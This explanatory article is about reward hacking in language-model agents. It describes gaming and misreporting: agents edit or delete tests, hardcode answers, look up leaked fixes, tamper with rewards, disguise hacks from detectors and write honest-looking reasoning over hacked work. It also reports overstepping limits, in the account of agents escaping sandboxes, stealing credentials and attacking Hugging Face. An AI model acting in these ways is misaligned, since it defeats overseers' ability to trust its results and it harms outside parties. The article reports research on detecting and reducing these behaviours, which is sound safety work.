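Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the fault. Suppose a shop's program crashes when a customer's basket is empty, and the tests check the totals for one empty basket and three with items in them. An agent can pass these tests in several ways.

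| What the agent does | Do the tests pass? | Is the fault fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Alters or deletes the tests | Yes | No |
| Stores the right totals for the four tested baskets | Yes | Only for those baskets |
| Ends the program early with a signal that means success | Yes | No |
| Finds the published fix and copies it | Yes | Yes |

An agent that copies a published fix produces correct code, so extra tests cannot detect the copying. But the agent learns to find answers instead of working them out, which does not help when a customer has a new fault with no published fix.

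The answer to a coding task is often still in the environment because resetting a repository to an old version does not delete the newer ones. Gui cites reports of agents reading later versions on SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks. The software company Cursor reported that one leading model had looked up the fix rather than worked it out in most of the tasks it solved. The model's score dropped substantially when Cursor blocked access to the version history and the web.

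### Why hard tasks teach shortcuts

Even a rare shortcut can dominate what an agent learns from a task it can't otherwise do. Suppose an agent attempts such a task 1,000 times. It uses a shortcut in 20 attempts, which all succeed, and works honestly in the other 980, which all fail. All of its successes therefore come from the shortcut.

| Honest success rate | Honest successes | Successful shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of rewarded attempts |
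|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 784 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. On the easy task, the rewarded behaviour is nearly always honest programming, but on the impossible task it is always the shortcut. Developers need hard tasks to improve a strong model, and among thousands of hard tasks some will be impossible by mistake.

### Searching for answers that are not there

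Gui tested whether models look for a published answer even when none is available. Gui took 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The tasks did not appear in existing benchmarks. Gui removed all later versions from each repository, blocked the network and installed very little other software. The agents had to propose a fix, and could read the code but not change it. Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

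Nearly every model tried to recover the answer, typically after honest work stopped making progress. Some agents looked for later versions of the code with ordinary tools, some searched the version-control software's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run, GLM 5.3 Flash recalled that a published fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code.

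Gui did not count every look at old versions as cheating. Listing a project's full history is normal practice, and so is reproducing a fix from memory of the training data. Still, cheating is hard to distinguish from normal work. In one task, a program would not build, and all eight models inspected the installed packages, as an engineer would. This was the only behaviour that Gui flagged in Claude Opus 4.8.

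The models differed widely. Across ten of the tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one flagged search in nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so only in the build task. More models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, and two models searched on a task with a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with seven on a task with 1.03. Gui marked a task if any of the three runs contained a search, so these counts are not rates per attempt. A model that searches in 30 percent of its runs would be marked on 66 percent of tasks.

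Gui attributes the searching to a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. That would explain why models keep looking where nothing can be found, but the experiment did not test it because it compared finished models, not the same model before and after training. A model could also have picked up the habit from text about programming, since human programmers look for existing fixes too. The instructions Gui describes apparently did not forbid searching. Other audits Gui cites found that agents take fewer shortcuts when the prompt names the forbidden ones, so some of the searching may come from a loose reading of the task. The comparison did not include GPT or Qwen models.

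### From cheating on tests to other harm

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns to cheat in training also becomes worse in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design. The Anthropic team first made sure the model knew three ways to cheat on coding tasks. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats, and in another, the model trained on synthetic documents that mentioned them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process, where the three cheats worked.

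Six evaluations measured misaligned behaviour, including whether the model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. In the version with synthetic documents, scores on all six got worse as the model began to hack. The team defined this point as successful hacks in more than 2 percent of episodes. They also trained a model in the same environments while discouraging hacks, which helps separate the effects of learning to cheat from any effects of long reinforcement learning itself.

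In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment, in which it trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack these environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then went ahead with the attack. The original model, before this training, never made an unauthorised attack.

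Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. But it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would have revealed little of the problem.

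The contrast with the starting model shows that something in training produced the attacks. That contrast alone can't show that hacking was responsible, because the two models also differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received. The researchers concluded only tentatively that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for real incidents.

### Do hackable environments overstate the risk?

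One objection is that the researchers picked environments they knew to be faulty. Companies look for such faults and fix them, so a normal training run should contain far fewer. Anthropic describes its experiment as a plausible picture of a training run in which the company had not put much effort into preventing and detecting hacks. The results therefore show what can happen in a run with many loopholes, and the size of the effect does not transfer to a run with few.

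If 1 percent of environments are hackable, a model that never hacks loses at most 1 percent of the available reward, so the overall pressure to hack is weak. But the agent may be able to recognise the faulty environments, and hacking those still earns the full reward, an advantage that is greatest when honest attempts fail. A small share of faulty environments could thus teach a model to cheat only when it recognises a chance to, and developers would find that kind of cheating hardest to notice.

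Hackable environments are not rare either. Gui cites an audit called BenchJack that found exploitable flaws in nearly all the agent benchmarks it examined. Benchmarks are for testing, and companies may build their training environments more carefully. But when OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found hacks that had earned reward in its own training runs.

### Learning to please the grader

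Hacker-Opus misbehaved when it could see a grader, so it may have learned not just a set of tricks but to do whatever it expected the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and compare it with the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of towards the coin. The work came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

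Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may habitually skip difficult tests without considering who grades it. A reward-seeker may also behave well, as long as it expects good behaviour to score best. In one example, a model had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

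Watching for a model's reasoning about the grader is an unreliable way to detect reward-seeking, because the model can act on its expectations without writing them down. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal also behave identically when the grader rewards what the designer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

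They made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of synthetic documents. For the first copy, the documents stated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The measure is

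grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops.

If the first copy wrote comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Having the two authorities disagree rules out some benign explanations for a gap. With only one set of documents, a model might write more comprehensions because it had just read a lot about them, or because it inferred that users liked them too.

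Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints (copies saved during training) from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. Whether it kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

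The measure was checked on models whose tendency to hack was already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack. Its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had taken up hacking less strongly.

These checks don't fully rule out the possibility that a late checkpoint absorbs the planted facts more firmly than an early one, which would widen its gap even if its leaning towards graders had not grown. The o3 result also comes from a single run of a 2025 model, and the checkpoints predate the safety training that a released model receives. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to a grader without anyone intending to teach it to hack.

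### Mixed results in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's experiments exactly because they don't have its models or environments. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the 2025 study using open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used programming-contest problems, filtered out the easy ones and made the environments vulnerable to the same three cheats.

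When the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models gave misaligned responses after this training.

| Model | Average of six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
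|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

In three of the four runs, most of the average misalignment came from the evaluation about framing a colleague. If a model's character had changed broadly, it should have done worse on the other evaluations too. Olmo 32B's average was clearly higher than that of a model given the same training with the cheats disabled. The increase was less certain for the first run of Olmo 7B, because the comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned.

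Some of the harm may also have come from the documents. Training on these descriptions of the cheats made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned than its original version.

Unexpectedly, models trained with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy still learned to hack, but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning could mistake such a model for an honest one. These models also tended to be less misaligned in the evaluations.

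The research group EleutherAI had trouble getting models to hack at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The team tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Hacking grew very slowly unless the team prompted the models to look for exploits. In one run it grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that contained errors but passed weak tests.

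The team then trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent.

A related experiment trained GPT-4.1 on examples of hacks that did only minor harm. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. Training on tasks without oversight also increased hacks that required evading oversight, from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were all synthetic and had a similar structure, which makes it easier for hacking to carry over from one to another. GPT-4.1 generalised this way more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

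These experiments all show that models can apply a learned hack to new tasks. Their results differ on how easily a model discovers hacks for itself and how far the damage spreads. The weaker results in small models are compatible with the stronger ones in Anthropic's models, since a small model may never find the exploit that a large one would learn from. The training method also matters, since the GPT-OSS models learned hacks readily from direct examples but not from documents followed by reinforcement learning.

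### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a very hard cybersecurity evaluation, escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the agents' search for answers.

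The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already cheated to get the secret code that each task asked for. From what they had read about the evaluation, they expected the scorer to check how they had got the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so their answers would have passed. Much like the model that answered 4, the agents were acting on a belief about the grader.

Impossible tasks clearly contributed. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were also more likely to participate.

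The contribution of training is less certain. OpenAI states in its technical report that cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also increased during one of those runs. Some of this behavior was rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI concludes that such rewards may have contributed to what the model did later.

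That is a reasonable inference, but nobody has reported training the same model without those rewards to see whether it would still have attacked. The evidence about training also comes only from OpenAI, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover training. Hacker-Opus carried out a similar attack in Anthropic's simulation of the incident, which makes the explanation more plausible but can't establish what happened in a different company's model.

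OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. In preliminary tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure was in some cases more than 100 times lower when it ran with the instructions and tools of OpenAI's products. If these results hold, the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, and training may have produced a tendency to cheat that ordinary instructions mostly suppress.

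A separate set of incidents is harder to attribute to reward. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access. It found that the models were reckless and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, for example by treating the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic found no single cause in training for this biased reasoning. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning, but if the rewards had encouraged it, it would probably have become more common as training went on, and it did not. Anthropic did not search for the source of the recklessness, so these findings do not explain it.

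### How current models compare

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 measures. One measure is how often a model hacks its reward in 25 test scenarios. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports these rates from the tracker.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
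| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each of the 25 scenarios contributes 4 percentage points, so a rate of 0.8 percent means that Gray Swan ran the scenarios several times or gave partial scores. A model that always hacked in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a single scenario could explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. More runs of the same scenarios would measure a model's hacking rate in each one more precisely but would not show how it behaves in new scenarios. Even a model that hacked in none of 25 independent scenarios could have a true rate of up to 11 percent across similar ones, at the 95 percent confidence level.

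The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is too large for a few scenarios to explain, so companies are evidently releasing models with very different tendencies to hack. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked about half the time or more. Their order is less certain, since the 12 points between them amount to three scenarios.

These percentages don't measure how often models hack in everyday use, where most tasks offer no tempting loophole. A low rate also does not carry over to harsher conditions. Anthropic built a simulated cybersecurity task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent, always after writing that the environment was simulated. A reward-seeking model could also get a low rate by detecting that a test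 rewards honesty, so Højmark and colleagues recommend examining checkpoints during training as well as the finished model.

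## How can reward hacking be detected and reduced?

Early stopping, visit-frequency penalties, reward-model ensembles and domain randomisation limit the damage from a faulty score or simulator without locating the fault. Designers can also look for the fault itself, or for behaviour that exploits it, with methods that work regardless of which terms the reward contains. They can apply the first of these methods before training begins.

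### Auditing an environment before training

In an audit, someone tries to earn the reward without doing the task and then closes any loophole that works. Rajan had a language model write code changes (patches) that would pass a task's tests without fixing the fault. Rajan ran most of the passing patches alongside the project's real fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the real fix. The table shows results for 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

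| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch that differs from the real fix only on an unusual input may still be a valid solution, so the last column is the stricter measure. By either measure, the stronger model found more than twice as many hackable tasks as the weaker one. An environment that passes an audit by a weak attacker may therefore be hackable by the policy trained in it.

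Comparing patches with the real fix also prevents false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 did not have access to the fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the fix itself.

A successful attack shows that a task can be hacked, but agents may not hack it in practice. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacker could hack 9 of 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 passing ones from five leading models. Wrong solutions were more common in data used to train an open coding agent, where a reviewing model labelled 60 of 873 rewarded solutions (6.9 percent) as wrong. One of them recognised the test's random numbers and looked up its answers in a table. The figure rises to 10.5 percent if it includes every solution that either of two reviewing models rejected. No person checked the labels.

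Rajan repairs a task by adding a test that the real fix passes and the exploit fails. Both conditions need to be checked by running the code, because 65 of 105 new tests written by a language model rejected the real fix and would have penalised correct work. With both checks, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the training data.

Each new test blocks a known exploit, but others may remain. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found hacks in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

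### Searching for loopholes with an agent

Xiaomi repeatedly searched its environments for exploits before training its latest models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that started with exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files, and then looked for new ones. It found many that the team had not seen in training and that the team's clean-up procedures had missed. The engineers fixed these and ran the agent again, which found more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

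That is a good stopping rule, but it depends on how well the hack agent searches. A policy changes during training and may find a hack that the agent missed, so Xiaomi also audited the policy's attempts throughout. When a grading model confirmed that a coding solution relied on a leaked answer, it set the reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts for both models. This figure excludes any hacks that the checks missed or could not confirm.

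In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments before training teams of up to nine language-model agents in them, but they found many faults only after training had begun. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, some of them for crashes or wrong grades rather than reward hacks. In the most widespread loophole, found in 60 environments, the agents received part of the reference answer, for instance through hidden test names in an error message.

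Every one to three days, the team searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious commands and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed what happened in the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment. Successful exploits are likely to turn up there because they often outscore honest work.

When the team closed one route to a hack, agents often found another. After the team removed later versions of the code from one set of repositories, 24 of 66 sessions in an audit downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team could not always block the whole network because some tasks needed to download packages, so it wrote rules for individual addresses. These rules also had to cover public package registries, which could supply a later version of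 the code.

### Stress-testing the grader

An evaluator stress test gives the grader outputs whose quality the designer already knows. The easiest ones to try take no skill to produce. In one of Avalon's tasks, agents had to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a format for code on the web. A program that printed "error" for every case earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

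Where a program has to tell valid cases from invalid ones, Zarov and colleagues correct the score for chance with Youden's J:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1.

A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average. If 93 percent of the cases were invalid, the program that rejects everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 93 percent.

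Designers can also change the test cases in ways that make no difference to an honest solution. One Avalon agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. Instead, it stored the correct outputs for the public test programs in a table and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. The grader used altered copies of the programs, but only with renamed variables and different spacing. Neither change affected the agent's table, which matched all 518 altered programs. When the team also rewrote constants and added unnecessary brackets, the table failed on 98.6 percent. Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every submission.

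Rajan's version starts from correct scientific results and damages them, for example by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Across 40 tasks and 780 damaged outputs, five graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table. An agent told to attack these tasks had finished four of the five with faulty graders and earned no reward on them, so the two methods find different faults.

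A stress test covers only the changes its designer thought of. Stricter grading can also hurt honest agents. Zarov and colleagues had to fix 23 environments where checks blocked honest work or other faults hid its results.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Even a repaired environment may contain exploits, so designers also need to notice when a policy starts to use them. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that need no access to the true reward. The detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller network that people have found acceptable.

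At regular intervals during a run, the detector calculates how likely each policy would be to take each action in the current state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

distance = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for the same action, and the sum covers all actions. The distance is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. The detector then takes either the mean of these distances over the run or their range.

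The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Task and proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway ramp, speed near the ramp only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway ramp, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
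| Lane bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector works on every task. The range may do better in the pandemic task because the problematic policies depart sharply from the trusted one on a few days, when they impose restrictions early, and an average would dilute those differences. But a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which detector to choose. The samples are also small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, so each of the 21 pairs accounts for almost five points of the result.

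More fundamentally, a policy's distance from the trusted policy does not show whether it is better or worse, because a policy that has found an excellent new strategy also differs from the trusted one.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. The combination caught 81.7 percent of the hacks, and 78.4 percent of its alarms were correct. However, the two detectors whose removal hurt the results most both compare the proxy with the true objective, which designers often cannot measure.

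The share of correct alarms also depends on how common hacking is. Hacking occurred in 21.3 percent of the labelled episodes, which implies that about 6 percent of episodes without hacking set off an alarm. If the same detectors were run on 10,000 episodes with only 100 hacks, they would catch about 82 hacks and raise about 600 false alarms.

### Why punishing detected hacks can leave others

The obvious response to a detected hack is to withhold its reward. This makes detectable hacks less common, but it also means that any hacks still being rewarded are ones the detector missed.

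Suppose an agent attempts an impossible task 1,000 times. In 100 attempts it hacks openly, for example by deleting the tests. In another 10 it disguises the hack as a normal solution. A detector catches 95 percent of the open hacks and 20 percent of the disguised ones.

| Type of hack | Rewarded without the detector | Rewarded with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 5 |
| Disguised | 10 | 8 |

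The disguised hacks rise from 9 to 62 percent of the rewarded attempts, so the agent now learns mostly disguised hacking from this task. Meanwhile, the hacking rate the detector measures may keep falling.

A larger penalty doesn't necessarily help. If a successful hack earns 1 point and the detector catches a fifth of disguised hacks, the penalty must exceed 4 points before disguised hacking loses points on average. Every false alarm would then deduct the same penalty from an honest attempt.

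Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in training must withstand a policy optimised against it. One precaution is to keep a separate detector out of training and use it only to check the trained policy. Repairing the loophole is better where possible, because it removes the reward for both open and disguised reward hacking.

### Filtering what the agent learns from

A learning algorithm can discard a suspicious step instead of penalising it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a filter that predicts how each new step would change the agent's behaviour. The filter discards the step if that change would be harmful according to the agent's existing estimates.

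The agent first trains on data without hacks, from which it learns a reward model and an estimate of future returns. Later, when a reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new step and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then runs both copies and scores each run as

score = Σ γᵗR̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿQ̂(sₙ, aₙ).

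The sum covers the first n steps. R̂ is the reward model's prediction for a step, and Q̂ is the estimated return from step n onwards. Both stay fixed during the comparison. The program keeps the new step only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy.

In a small grid world called Box Moving, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but pressing a cell at the bottom gives 5 unearned points. Collecting these points repeatedly pushes the box down. The agent first trained in a version without this bonus, so its reward model predicted no reward for pressing the cell. A copy of the agent that learned from the bonus kept returning to the cell, but this behavior scored lower than pushing the box up under the old reward estimates.

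Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one robot task, an arm earned 50 points from a hidden button if it stayed in a small region for 15 frames. In the other two, extreme movements triggered a bonus that represented a sensor fault. The researchers collected the initial robot data using random movements because these rarely triggered the bonuses.

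In all seven tasks, agents with the filter performed about as well on the true objective as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the filter. A penalty for departing from a reference policy often could not match this result. In one grid world, no penalty strength ranked the best policy above both the reference policy and the hack in any of the ten runs.

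The initial data provided much of the protection. Agents that used a frozen reward model and no filter matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter mattered where the frozen model made errors. In a grid world with a forbidden shortcut, removing the filter led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in true performance.

Discarding suspicious steps also worked better than giving them a large negative reward. The penalised steps stayed in the agent's stored experience and made the copies less likely to learn the hack during later comparisons. This made it harder for the program to detect new steps that would lead to the hack.

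If the estimated returns of both copies are within ε of their true returns, keeping a step can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. A designer can't check ε without measuring the true reward, and small losses could add up over many accepted steps. The filter also accepts any hack that the reward model already scores highly. In CoastRunners, an example given by Opryshko and colleagues, a model that had learned to reward points for targets would also score circling the lagoon highly.

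### Planting exploits to measure hacking

To compare these remedies, researchers need to know how often an agent hacks. In an ordinary environment, someone has to judge each suspicious case. A hack-verifiable environment contains exploits that the designer planted, so a program can check whether the agent used them. For instance, the designer could leave an answer file in a folder and record every attempt to open it. The text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* work this way.

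The resulting rate covers only the planted exploits. A model may avoid an obvious answer file because it recognises a test or because earlier training penalised that hack, but still use other exploits. Designers also can't plant exploits they haven't thought of, such as the new routes Xiaomi's hack agent found.

Planted exploits could also help estimate how many exploits an audit has missed. Suppose an auditor finds 40 accidental exploits and 16 of 20 planted ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the auditor has probably found about 80 percent of the accidental exploits, which means there are about 50 in total and 10 remain hidden. Planted exploits are likely to be easier to find, though, in which case more than 10 remain.

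### Limiting what a hack teaches

Designers who cannot prevent every hack can try to stop the remaining ones from causing wider harm. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that the exploit is permitted. The idea is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions may learn to ignore instructions in general, while a model given permission learns only to do what the prompt allows.

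MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation in their 2025 experiments on coding tasks. They changed one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, to permit hacking. This reduced misaligned behaviour at the end of training by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still hacked in over 99 percent of cases during training. Inoculation thus reduced the wider misalignment that resulted from hacking but did not teach the model to solve the tasks honestly. Developers would still need to check whether the model hacks when deployed without that permission.

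Gradient routing is meant to confine reward hacking to a part of the network that developers can remove. Normally, each training example can adjust all of a network's parameters. With gradient routing, developers label some examples as hacks and let those examples adjust only a chosen group of parameters. After training, they delete that group or switch it off.

This could also help with unlabelled hacks. If the chosen parameters already produce a similar hack, training on the unlabelled one may mostly strengthen those parameters and barely change the rest of the network. But the network could still learn an unfamiliar hack in other parameters, and deleting the chosen ones may remove useful abilities that developed alongside the hack. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and their tests included a reinforcement learning agent in a small grid world.

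### How realistic were the tests?

The environment audits come closest to practice, because Xiaomi and the Avalon team repaired environments that they used to train large models. But finding a loophole does not show how much it would have harmed the trained model. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the repairs. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests harm training, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The experiment used short programming problems, and the effect could be larger on longer tasks, which give an agent more room to hack.

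MacDiarmid and colleagues also used real training environments, but their model knew the cheats in advance. Their result is therefore good evidence about known cheats but weaker evidence about exploits a model discovers itself.

The detectors have been tested on much easier cases. Pan and colleagues used 74 policies from traffic and pandemic simulators, and Shihab and colleagues used games, simulated robots and purpose-built tasks. Neither study tested the detectors against a policy that had trained for a long time to avoid them.

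Modification-considering value learning relies the most on artificial settings. The researchers added the flaws in its robot tasks themselves, as bonuses that random movements rarely triggered. The main experiments also used the true dynamics of each environment to compare the two copies. Outside a simulator, the agent would need a learned model of the world, which Opryshko and colleagues tested only in Box Moving. Training two copies to check each suspicious step would also take far more computation for a large language model than for the small networks in these experiments.
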